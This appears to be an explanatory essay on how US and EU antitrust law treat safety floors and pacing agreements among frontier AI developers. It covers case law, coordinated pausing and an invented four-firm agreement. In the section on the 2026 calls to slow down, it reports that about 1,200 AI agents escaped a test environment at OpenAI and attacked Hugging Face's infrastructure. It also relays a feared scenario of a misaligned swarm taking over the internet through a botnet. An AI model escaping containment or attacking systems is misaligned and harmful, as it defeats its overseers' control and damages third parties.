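# Antitrust law and safety agreements among AI developers

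## What competition law asks when rivals agree on safety

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, limits what competing companies may do together. Its central rule forbids rivals to agree on things they would otherwise compete on, such as prices, how much each firm produces, or when to release a new version. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability, compete hard on release timing, but some of them now say they should coordinate on safety.

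Developers could coordinate mildly by warning one another about accidents. They could also agree on a safety floor, a minimum level of safety effort or testing that every party must meet. The most ambitious form is a pacing agreement, under which developers slow or pause building or releasing more capable models, often after a stated trigger. A developer that has promised its rivals two months of testing before every release cannot shorten the testing to release sooner and win their customers. Whether the promise is lawful depends largely on how courts and competition authorities view that loss of competition.

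### Why a developer might want to bind its rivals

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, gave the standard version of the argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Companies in most industries have commercial reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous goods, injured people sue and regulators step in. Those pressures look weaker in AI. Buyers cannot easily tell how safe a complex model is, so they will not pay extra for a safer one. Some of the harm would also fall on people who never bought the product, as when a car with bad brakes hits a pedestrian, and a developer has little financial reason to prevent harm it doesn't have to pay for. Safety work also takes money and time, and the time matters more if the first company to market keeps the customers.

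In a hypothetical example, two developers each choose whether to take care or hurry. If both take care, each gets a benefit of 3; if both hurry, each gets 2. If only one hurries, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each developer therefore does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1), so both hurry and each gets 2 when it could have had 3. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each has a reason not to.

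If the 3 and the 4 are swapped, joint care becomes the best outcome for both, and a developer hurries only if it expects the other to hurry. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a preprint from the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The preprint models a similar situation, called "Trust", in which both sides would rather pause but each fears being the only one to do so. In this situation, it may be enough that each developer can check what the other is doing. With the original numbers, checking is not enough, because a developer that is certain its rival will be careful still gains 1 by hurrying. The agreement then needs a penalty greater than 1.

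Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation between developers easier: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, large shared losses if nobody does, little loss for a developer that cooperates alone, and little gain for one that cheats. Checks and penalties help create the last two conditions, which is why serious proposals tend to include them.

The argument overstates how certain we can be that real developers are caught in this trap. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to the race, because no developer could be confident that the others would follow. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has since given a different reason. He writes in *We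 Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause "made little sense back then", since the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. A company that sees no use in pausing will carry on whatever it thinks of its rivals. Askell and colleagues also say that their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to moving first. They acknowledge research suggesting that latecomers often do better, and add that a front-runner with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

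### Why courts distrust agreements among rivals

Competition benefits customers because a developer that fears losing business to rivals cuts its prices and releases better models sooner. An agreement that removes this fear also removes the benefit, and the members of a cartel have a strong incentive to present their agreement as serving a respectable purpose. To an outsider, four companies withholding their best product because it is dangerous look the same as four companies withholding it to keep prices up.

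Safety complicates this because developers can also compete on it. Amodei describes Anthropic's aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". A shared minimum standard would require the least careful developers to improve, but it might give the most careful one less reason to exceed it. Felstead favors some legal room for a coordinated pause but still considers antitrust suspicion of agreements among competitors well founded, including in an industry as concentrated as AI.

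In the United States, the main law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, those words would outlaw much ordinary business, so the Supreme Court has long read them as covering only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to show that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably. Section 1 does not cover decisions a company makes alone, so a developer that pauses on its own judgment does not breach it, even if it hopes that others will do the same.

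American courts have two main ways of deciding what is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain kinds of agreement without examining their effects or the reasons for them. The Supreme Court explained in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* that "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". The law firm Holland & Knight lists price fixing, bid rigging, the division of markets and output restrictions as agreements of this kind. The drafter of a pacing agreement should worry about output restrictions, which are agreements among rivals to make, develop or release less than they otherwise would. Developers whose agreement falls under the per se rule cannot defend it by arguing that the model they held back was dangerous.

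Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. Since *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), courts have usually done this in stages. The plaintiff shows a substantial harm to competition, the defendants respond by showing a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff may then argue that less restrictive means would have produced the same benefit. Courts generally apply this more lenient test to ancillary restraints, which are restrictions that serve a wider legitimate collaboration and are reasonably necessary to it. Lawyers call a restriction "naked" if it has no such collaboration behind it.

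Holland & Knight call the choice between the two rules "outcome-determinative" for pacing agreements. This is true only if the court applies the per se rule, which in effect decides the case against the developers. Under the rule of reason, the court would consider the developers' justifications but could still rule against them, and Felstead doubts that it would accept safety as the kind of benefit that counts.

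Several enforcers can act on the same agreement. The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases under the Sherman Act, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge the same conduct under its own statute. State attorneys general can also sue, as can injured private parties, who may recover three times their loss. Even if a friendly administration in Washington decides not to prosecute a developer, the states and private plaintiffs can still sue.

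European Union law splits the inquiry into two steps, both of them in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Paragraph 1 bans agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and have the restriction of competition as their object or effect. A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by its nature that an authority need not prove its effects. For any other agreement it must prove them. Paragraph 3 then exempts an agreement that meets four conditions, and it has to meet all of them:

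- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the resulting benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable to those gains.
- It does not let the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

The companies carry the burden of proof at this second step. In one respect they are still better off than in America, where the per se rule bars this defense entirely. Even a restriction by object can in principle qualify under paragraph 3, although few do.

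The European Commission and national competition authorities enforce Article 101, and national courts apply it in private disputes, including claims for damages. Companies could once notify the Commission of an agreement to seek an individual exemption, but Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that the EU abolished these exemptions in 2004. Developers must now judge for themselves whether their agreement satisfies Article 101(3), and they bear the consequences if they are wrong. Article 101 also applies to American developers that sell in Europe, because it covers agreements that companies carry out on the European market, wherever they signed them.

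### The calls of 2026 to slow down

Until recently, this issue was discussed mostly in policy papers. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warned that the risk of antitrust scrutiny might deter laboratories even from cooperation with proven benefits. His examples were fairly modest, such as joint safety testing and pooling resources. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised a much larger possibility. Its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system that can design and build its own successor without human help. In the essay, Anthropic wrote that it expected it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner".

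As Felstead recounts, the essay set demanding conditions for a pause. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped, and somebody would have to define what triggers the pause and what lifts it. Anthropic thought that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. In the example with invented numbers above, a developer that prefers joint care to exploiting a rival would talk this way. Anthropic was stating an expectation, not making an offer. Still, Felstead says the legal difficulty comes before all the questions of design, because the features that would make a pause work (commitments, notification, verification, and consequences for defectors) would also prove an agreement among competitors.

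Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026, after two developments persuaded him that safety research needed more time. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. Second, in July, about 1,200 AI agents escaped their test environment at OpenAI and, according to Holland & Knight, hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He specified that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

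His plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to this step. In the second, developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

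Amodei acknowledged that the second step raises questions of competition law. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", which a footnote explains as "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column hostile to the plan, also quotes him as saying it would help, "for antitrust reasons", if the US government were to "mediate or at least enable these discussions". The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, quotes his view that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" without waiting for Congress to legislate.

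Commentators interpret the request for a waiver differently. Constantin reads it as asking permission for competitors to discuss safety, while The New Indian Express reads it as asking permission for them to agree on limits to the rate of progress. The second is a far larger request, because permission to talk would protect the meetings but leave any limit agreed there open to legal challenge.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied on the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He added that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access and that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at the company for weeks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right." Outlook India reports in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep newly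 developed capabilities from the public. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a variation on the proposal within hours.

These endorsements contain less than the headlines suggested, and none named a limit or a trigger. Altman's one concrete promise concerned evaluators, a measure a company can adopt without anyone else's consent. Musk's suggestion is legally more delicate because, although any one developer may keep a new capability to itself, an agreement among several to do so is an output restriction in the plain sense. The endorsements were still enough for four consumers to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI. Stan (2026) reported the suit in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* eight days after the essay. AI companies have also asked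 Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

By November, the second step in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, had become one in which "democratic governments and industry work together", and most of the proposal was an outline for legislation. Amodei presents what Anthropic has done in the meantime as voluntary and unilateral. Legislation and unilateral action both happen to be legally safe, since a company that obeys a statute or acts alone is not conspiring with its rivals. He also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is in tension with Anthropic's June statement.

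### An invented agreement among four developers

None of these public statements contains enough terms for a legal analysis, so this section uses an invented agreement between invented companies. Four developers, with 40, 25, 20 and 10 percent of sales, accept the following clauses.

| Clause | What each developer promises |
|---|---|
| A | To report safety incidents to the other three |
| B | To run an agreed set of tests before it releases a model |
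| C | To spend at least 15 percent of its research compute (the computing power it uses for research) on safety |
| D | To hold back any model that fails the tests |
| E | To admit an outside auditor and to pay a $500 million penalty for a breach |

The clauses restrict some parties more than others. Under clause C, a developer that now uses 6 percent of its research compute for safety has to move 9 percentage points from other work, much of it presumably on new capabilities. A developer that already uses 20 percent loses only the freedom to drop below 15 percent later. Only clause D can keep a finished product off the market. Because the four parties' combined share of sales is 95 percent, a customer who wants something better than what they have released can turn only to suppliers with the remaining 5 percent.

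Clause E partly reduces a developer's fear of being the only careful one. If the auditor catches four breaches in five, a developer that cheats should expect to pay $400 million on average. A developer that stands to earn $600 million by releasing a failed model would still profit on average. The clauses also don't specify who writes the tests or how long a failed model must be withheld, and a lawyer would want to know both before giving an opinion.

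## Writing down the agreement: what binds whom

The four developers in the invented example signed one document, which a plaintiff could show to a judge to prove they had agreed. Real developers may leave less evidence. Suppose the four had signed nothing, and each held back its next model for eight weeks in the same spring. They may have conspired, or they may have read the same alarming research and decided separately to wait. Section 1 covers only the conspiracy, even though customers wait eight weeks in both cases.

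### Acting alike without agreeing

*Algorithmic collusion* (2021) quotes two American judges on this limit. Richard Posner wrote that Section 1 "does not require sellers to compete" and only forbids them to agree not to compete. Stephen Breyer wrote that courts had almost uniformly found no agreement where each company set its own price, even if it did so because it believed its competitors would do the same. Breyer was writing about prices, but his reasoning should also apply to release dates. If a developer delays a model because it expects its rivals to delay theirs, that alone is not an agreement.

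Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is common in markets with few sellers. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone subscribers sued the big regional phone companies, alleging that all of them had obstructed new entrants and stayed out of one another's territories. The subscribers quoted one chief executive as saying that entering a neighbor's territory "might be a good way to turn a quick dollar" but would not be right. The Court still held that the complaint should be dismissed, because a plaintiff must allege facts that suggest an agreement, and parallel behavior is just as consistent with independent decisions. The Court also worried that gathering evidence in antitrust cases is so expensive that defendants may settle even weak claims.

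Plaintiffs therefore look for "plus factors", the extra facts that turn parallel behavior into evidence of an agreement. Typical ones are a shared motive, frequent contact between the companies, and conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same. In *Starr v. Sony BMG*, a federal appeals court revived a complaint against record companies because it contained enough facts to suggest an agreement, as *Twombly* requires.

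The last of these plus factors is awkward for AI developers. Anthropic has said publicly that a pause by one laboratory would achieve little beyond changing who leads. If it and its rivals later paused together, a plaintiff could quote that statement as evidence that none of them would have stopped alone. The developers' best answer would be that each had its own reason to stop. For example, after OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, a developer might well fear that its own model would attack someone and that the victims would sue. That explanation would be less convincing if all four developers stopped and restarted on the same days.

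In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court set out how much evidence a plaintiff needs at trial to prove a conspiracy. Monsanto, a chemicals manufacturer, had refused to renew its contract with Spray-Rite, which sold herbicides at a discount, after other distributors complained about Spray-Rite's prices. An appeals court thought that complaints followed by a termination were enough to infer a conspiracy. The Supreme Court disagreed, because distributors naturally complain about cheaper rivals. It required evidence that tends to rule out independent action and points to "a conscious commitment to a common scheme".

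Spray-Rite still won because it had such evidence. A Monsanto manager testified that the company had warned price-cutting distributors that they would not get enough of a new herbicide unless they kept to its suggested prices. When one refused, Monsanto complained to that distributor's parent company, and the distributor then told Monsanto that it would charge the suggested price.

In the AI industry, the equivalent of a complaint might be a researcher at one laboratory calling a rival to say that its planned release is reckless. If the rival then delays the release, the sequence alone is weak evidence of an agreement. If the rival calls back to say it will wait as long as the first laboratory waits too, the two have probably agreed. Courts may also be stricter with rival laboratories than *Monsanto* implies, because a manufacturer and its distributors have to talk to each other to do business,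 whereas a court would see fewer innocent reasons for rivals to discuss release dates.

### Offers that no rival accepts

A company can break the law even if its attempt to reach an agreement fails. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair methods of competition", and the FTC applies it to invitations to collude. The agency's definition, reproduced on the legal news site JD Supra, covers a message telling a competitor that the sender is ready to coordinate "on price or output or other important terms of competition".

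The Federal Trade Commission (1992) used this theory against Quality Trailer Products, whose representatives had told a competitor that its axle prices were too low and that the industry had room for both firms. In a 2014 case about barcode resellers, the FTC acted against the sender even though one competitor never replied to its emails. The law firm Skadden concludes that a company should ignore such a message, disavow it or, where appropriate, report it to the authorities.

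Making the offer in public does not necessarily help. Mondaq's *Aggressive US FTC Enforcement of Invitation to Collude Cases in Full Swing* cites the FTC's 2006 case against Valassis, a seller of newspaper advertising inserts, which allegedly used a conference call with stock analysts, open to anyone, to invite its only significant competitor to collude. However, a more recent FTC settlement that Mondaq describes barred a company from discussing customers or prices with competitors but let it keep giving information to the public through websites and advertising. The courts have also limited Section 5. According to *Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced*, an appeals court set aside an FTC order against makers of gasoline additives that had announced their price increases in the press, because each had acted independently.

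Amodei's September essay has some features of an invitation. He publicly urged his competitors to coordinate on limits to the rate of progress, which is arguably an important term of competition. However, he also wrote that some of this coordination would need government support, and American law protects companies that jointly ask the government for legislation, even if it would restrict competition. Altman's reply weakened that protection somewhat. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him as saying that OpenAI need not "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin. But he was proposing to begin the work of giving the public confidence in safety, which is much vaguer than a slowdown. Stan reports that the consumers suing the developers built their complaint from public statements of this kind. They need to show an agreement,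 because only the FTC can enforce Section 5, and an unanswered invitation gives customers no claim for damages.

### Four contracts with one auditor

Developers might try to avoid an agreement with one another by each signing a separate contract with the same outside auditor. Antitrust lawyers picture this as a wheel, with the auditor as the hub and the contracts as the spokes. A court treats the contracts as a single "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy only when it also finds a rim, meaning some understanding among the developers themselves.

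The classic example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939). Two movie theater chains wanted protection from cheaper theaters that showed films later. They wrote to eight film distributors and asked each to require those theaters to charge a minimum admission price and stop showing double features. Each letter listed the addresses of all eight, according to StudyBuddy Pro's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States*, a case summary for law students. Every distributor therefore knew that its competitors had received the same request, and all of them accepted. The Court held that a company joins a conspiracy if it accepts an invitation to take part in a plan that will restrain trade, knowing that the plan involves concerted action. The Court also counted it against the distributors that they offered only weak evidence of having acted separately when stronger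 evidence was available.

An auditor's contracts could form a rim, meaning an agreement among the developers themselves, in several ways. The clearest is a clause that obliges one developer to stop when another developer's model fails. A clause under which the contract takes effect only once all four developers have signed would be almost as strong evidence, since no developer could then claim to have signed without regard to the others. Without clauses like these, the evidence is much weaker. A developer has a good argument that it decided alone if its insurer demanded an audit and it would have hired the auditor whatever its rivals did.

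The same distinction applies to the first step of Amodei's plan. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as an example of the organizations that would place evaluators inside developers. METR could work inside all four companies and check whether each was keeping its own published commitments, without linking one company's releases to another's. It would become a hub if it started relaying promises between developers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* accordingly advises companies to keep the collaboration narrow and continue making their own decisions independently.

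### The coordinated pausing scheme

The most developed plan for a pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who published *Coordinated pausing* in 2023. Felstead sets out its five steps:

1. An evaluator tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and publishes no related research.
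3. The other developers learn of the failure, and they too stop developing and deploying similar models and publishing related research.
4. During the pause, researchers analyze the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. The developers resume work only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

The scheme goes further than clause D of the four-firm example, which applies only to the developer whose own model failed. If the smallest of the four fails a test, clause D holds back one model from a company with 10 percent of sales. Step 3 would also stop similar work at the other three, which together have 85 percent. A customer who depends on one of those three would lose an improvement even though that developer had not failed a test. Step 3 is this strict because a capability that appears in one model may soon appear in others built in much the same way. But it also means one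 company's test result directly reduces what its competitors make.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The table lists them from least to most legal exposure, based on Felstead's analysis of US law.

| Version | What holds a developer to the pause | How firmly it binds | Exposure under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation | Most firmly | None for obeying it |
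| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Weakly | Little, if each developer really decides alone |
| Mutual auditor | A contract with an auditor that the others also use | Fairly firmly | Substantial |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its rivals | Firmly, if a court will enforce it | Highest |

A law is the legally safest version and binds most firmly, but developers cannot enact one themselves. Among the three versions open to them, those that bind more firmly carry more legal risk. A pausing agreement probably binds more firmly than a contract with an auditor, because developers that have stopped work have a strong motive to sue a rival that has not. An auditor that depends on developers for its fees may be slower to sue one of them.

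Felstead thinks the mutual auditor is easier to defend than a formal agreement, which risks falling under the per se rule. An independent auditor that applied objective tests and had no discretion could help the developers argue for the rule of reason. He still regards the promise to stop when another company's model fails as something close to a coordinated limit on output. That seems right, because the auditor changes who runs the tests and sends the notices, but each developer still gives up its freedom to continue when a rival fails.

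Voluntary pausing also carries some risk, because Step 3 relies on the other developers hearing about a failure. If a developer telephoned its three main rivals to say that it had stopped and hoped they would do the same, the call would look much more like an invitation to collude than a public announcement would.

### What makes the promise hold also proves it

The features that make a pause effective also establish the existence and terms of an agreement, which Felstead calls "the real quagmire." In a lawsuit over the four-firm example, the written commitment in clause D would itself be the agreement, so the plaintiff would not need plus factors. Clause A requires the developers to contact one another about safety incidents. The outside auditor in clause E records who held back which model and when, and those records could later help customers show what they had lost. The $500 million penalty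 suggests that the developers expected holding back to cost them money, because they would not need a penalty if it were already in their interest.

Removing these features would make the agreement harder to prove but also less useful. Without an auditor, a developer could not tell whether its rivals had cheated. If there were no penalty for cheating, each developer in the original example, with payoffs of 4 and 3, would go back to hurrying.

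Leaving an agreement unwritten does not solve the legal problem either. Section 1 covers tacit agreements as well as express ones, and a judge or jury may well take secrecy as a sign that the parties knew they were doing wrong. According to the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, which Felstead quotes, the agreement itself is the offense and prosecutors need not prove any further act. Four executives who promised one another over dinner to pause development could therefore be liable before any of them had delayed a model.

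Writing down a safety agreement may be somewhat less risky than Felstead suggests, because a Section 1 plaintiff must prove not only that an agreement exists but also that it unreasonably restrains trade. Competitors routinely sign joint ventures and research contracts, and putting them in writing does not make them illegal. Written terms are dangerous mainly when the restraint would be unlawful anyway. If the restraint is reasonable, the developers lose little by writing it down, and a precise text may help them show that they went no further than safety required.

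The developers could instead turn some of the clauses into separate policies. Each could decide for itself to publish its safety incidents, run certain tests and devote 15 percent of its research compute to safety, without promising its rivals anything. These policies would have some legal force, because a company that misleads investors or customers about its safety practices can face claims under securities and consumer protection law. But any of the four could openly change its policy the following month, and the others would have no right to object.

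### Whether a court would collect the penalty

Clause E may also be unenforceable. Suppose one developer releases a model that failed the tests, the auditor reports it, and the developer refuses to pay the $500 million. The other three would have to sue, and the defendant could argue that clause D was an illegal restriction of output. American courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so if they accepted that argument, the defendant would keep its money.

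In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), a buyer of onions refused to pay the full price because, he said, the sale was part of an illegal scheme to keep onions off a commodity exchange. The Supreme Court made him pay because the sale was lawful in itself and could be separated from the scheme, but it would not have enforced conduct that the Sherman Act forbids. Under that rule, a penalty for releasing a failed model seems unenforceable if clause D is unlawful. A penalty for failing to report an incident under clause A might survive if the contract sets it separately. Drafters would therefore be wise to give each clause its own penalty and to state that the rest of the contract stands if a court strikes one clause out.

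European law leads to a similar result. Article 101(2) makes a prohibited agreement automatically void, although clauses that a court can separate from the unlawful ones may remain in force.

A penalty deters less if developers doubt that a court would enforce it. If they think there is only an even chance that a court would order payment, the expected cost of cheating falls from $400 million to $200 million. That would no longer deter a developer that could earn $300 million by releasing a failed model.

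The size of the penalty is also a problem, because American courts usually won't enforce a fixed sum far larger than the loss a breach could be expected to cause. The three other developers would have to identify that loss, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on the public rather than on them. Their most obvious loss would be the sales taken by the developer that released early. If they used those lost sales to justify the $500 million, they would be telling the court that clause D protects their sales from competition, which is what an antitrust plaintiff wants to prove.

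The developers could avoid some of this by each depositing the money with a third party in advance. Nobody would then need a court to collect it, and courts often refuse to help either side of an illegal bargain. The deposits would not make the restraint lawful, though, and they would be further evidence of it.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Many developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules for how the company will test its models and when it will hold one back. A framework is plainly unilateral if it commits the company to hold back a dangerous model whatever anyone else does. A framework under which the company pauses only if its rivals pause too is harder to classify.

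On Breyer's reasoning, such a condition is not in itself an agreement. A developer may see that its competitors have stopped and stop as well. But the wording and the audience matter. A developer that writes "we will take account of what other companies have released" is describing how it makes decisions, while one that writes "we will stop if the following three companies publish the same promise" is asking those companies to accept. If the three then publish it, a court could find an agreement under *Interstate Circuit*.

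Conditional promises also have a practical defect that pushes developers toward an agreement. If all four adopt the rule "we pause if the other three do", they keep their word whether everybody pauses or nobody does. The rule can't start a pause, because each developer is waiting for the others. Somebody has to propose a date, and the others have to be confident that everyone will keep to it, by which point they are making an agreement.

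Anthropic's June statement raises this difficulty because the company expected to slow down if others did so "in a verifiable manner". Anthropic can read a rival's announcement on its own, but it can hardly verify that training has stopped unless the rival lets someone inspect its computers or records, and the rival would presumably want the same in return. So the statement by itself looks unilateral, but the arrangements needed to meet its condition probably would not be.

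OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from 2018, contains a promise with a similar structure. The company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable work better than people) before OpenAI does. According to the charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

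Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, distinguishes OpenAI's promise to stop competing from its promise to assist. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting another company normally requires that company's consent, and the charter says that OpenAI will "work out specifics in case-by-case agreements". Felstead argues that one of these, once signed, might be an unlawful agreement to restrict output. He adds that the clause may never apply, since the charter doesn't define which projects qualify or what counts as close to building AGI.

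His analysis of the two halves is persuasive, but the legal result would depend on what assistance OpenAI gave. If it contributed researchers and computing power to a genuine joint project, it could argue that its promise not to compete was an ancillary restraint, meaning one reasonably necessary to make the project work. If it merely withdrew its own models and sent a few engineers, a court might see an agreement between two rivals that one of them should leave the market.

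## How a US court would classify a safety floor

Suppose a business customer sues the four AI developers over their signed agreement. The signatures show that the developers agreed, so the next dispute would be whether the per se rule or the rule of reason applies. Under the rule of reason, the customer would have to prove harm to competition, which usually takes economists and years of gathering evidence. Judges choose between the two rules by working through a series of questions, though not always in the same order.

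### What falls under the per se rule

A judge first asks whether the agreement is horizontal, meaning between competitors. The four developers' agreement is horizontal because they sell competing models. A contract between a developer and its supplier of computing power would be vertical, and courts almost always apply the rule of reason to vertical agreements.

The next question is whether the restraint is a kind that courts condemn per se. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). Small refiners in the Midwest were producing more gasoline than they could store and selling the surplus cheaply. The major oil companies each chose one or more of these refiners and bought their surplus to keep it from lowering the market price. The companies never agreed on a price, but the Court reinstated their criminal convictions because they had agreed to take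 supply off the market to raise prices. The Court refused to consider their argument that competition had become ruinous. It added that tacit approval from government employees would not have protected them.

A plaintiff would compare an AI model that failed the safety floor to the surplus gasoline, since both would have put downward pressure on rivals' prices if they had reached customers. The developers would answer that they want fewer accidents, while the oil companies wanted higher prices.

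*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) gives developers a better argument against the per se rule. The association that runs American college sports had limited how many football games its members could televise. The Supreme Court, as quoted by Felstead, described limits on output as "paradigmatic" restraints of trade, but it declined to apply the per se rule because college football requires some agreement among teams, such as on the size of the field and the number of players. The association still lost, because teams could play football without a cap on broadcasts. Developers would have trouble even getting a court to apply the rule of reason on this basis, since each already sells models without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

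Felstead also reads the case as allowing courts to avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, but the Court wrote that its decision did not rest on inexperience. Developers would do better to cite *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), which repeated an earlier statement that courts condemn practices per se only after "considerable experience with certain business relationships". No court has ruled on an agreement to withhold AI models that fail a safety test. The plaintiff would reply with *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), in which the Supreme Court applied the per se rule to doctors who had agreed on maximum fees, even though courts had seen few such cases in medicine. The rule applies to a familiar kind of agreement even in a new industry. The outcome would therefore depend on whether the judge sees the developers' agreement as a new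 kind of safety arrangement or as a familiar promise not to sell.

### Restrictions that support a real collaboration

Even a restriction that looks like price fixing or an output limit can escape the per se rule if it is ancillary to a real collaboration. The doctrine goes back to *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel* (1898). Six makers of iron pipe had divided cities among themselves and rigged their bids, and they argued that their prices were reasonable. William Howard Taft, then an appeals court judge, held that a promise not to compete could be lawful if it was ancillary to another lawful contract. For example, a person who sells a shop may promise not to open another one across the street, because buyers would otherwise pay much less for the shop. The pipe makers had no such contract, and their promises served only to restrain competition.

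Frank Easterbrook applied the idea to two retailers in *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), which Felstead also cites. One sold appliances and the other building materials. They built a store to share and agreed not to sell each other's main products there. An appeals court upheld the promise because neither company would have joined the project if the other could undercut it. Easterbrook defined a naked restraint as one "unaccompanied by new production or products".

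*Rothery Storage & Van Co. v. Atlas Van Lines* (1986) added an argument about free riding. Atlas, a national moving company, worked through local movers, some of which also took jobs on their own account while using Atlas's equipment, training and name. Atlas told them to stop or leave. An appeals court accepted the rule as ancillary, since Atlas would have invested less in its network if others could use it without paying. Atlas's small market share, about 6 percent, also helped its case, whereas the four developers have 95 percent of their market.

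In *Broadcast Music*, thousands of composers licensed their songs together for a single fee. This was literally price fixing, but the Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule. The license gave broadcasters immediate use of a vast catalog, which no composer could have offered alone, and each composer remained free to license songs separately. Developers would not have that freedom under Clause D, which bars a developer whose model fails from selling it on any terms.

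An ancillary restriction can still fail under the rule of reason. Minna Naranjo, an antitrust lawyer quoted in PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays*, calls the ancillary restraints doctrine a useful framework for compliance but "not … the entire antitrust analysis". The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) recommended that federal agencies clarify how they apply the doctrine, because its limits are unclear.

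### The shortened inquiry and the full one

Lawyers call the test between the two main ones a "quick look". A judge may presume harm without a full study of the market if "an observer with even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could see it (*California Dental Association v. FTC*, 1999). The defendants must then justify the restraint.

The dentists in that case had restricted one another's advertising of discounts and quality. A lower court found the harm obvious. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, because patients struggle to judge a dentist's claims and the restrictions might have protected them from misleading ones. That reasoning helps developers to some extent, since buyers cannot easily judge a model's safety either. It supports clause B more than clause D, because clause B might give buyers more reliable information, while clause D takes a product away from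 them. *Board of Regents* is less favorable to developers, because the Court required the association to justify its limit on broadcasts even without a detailed market analysis.

If the judge conducts the full inquiry, the plaintiff must first meet the test in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff can either offer direct evidence of harm, such as higher prices, lower output or worse quality, or show that the defendants have market power, meaning the ability to raise prices without losing too many customers, and add some evidence that the restraint harms competition. In that case, American Express had stopped shops from steering customers toward cheaper cards. The plaintiffs failed at this first stage because they showed that shops paid higher fees, but not that cardholders and shops taken together were worse off.

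A customer suing the four developers would find this stage easier. Their 95 percent share is strong evidence of market power unless new suppliers can enter quickly. If a model was ready in March and clause D kept it off the market until June, the delay would be evidence of lower output. The *American Express* opinion also suggests that plaintiffs can define the market less precisely when the defendants are direct rivals.

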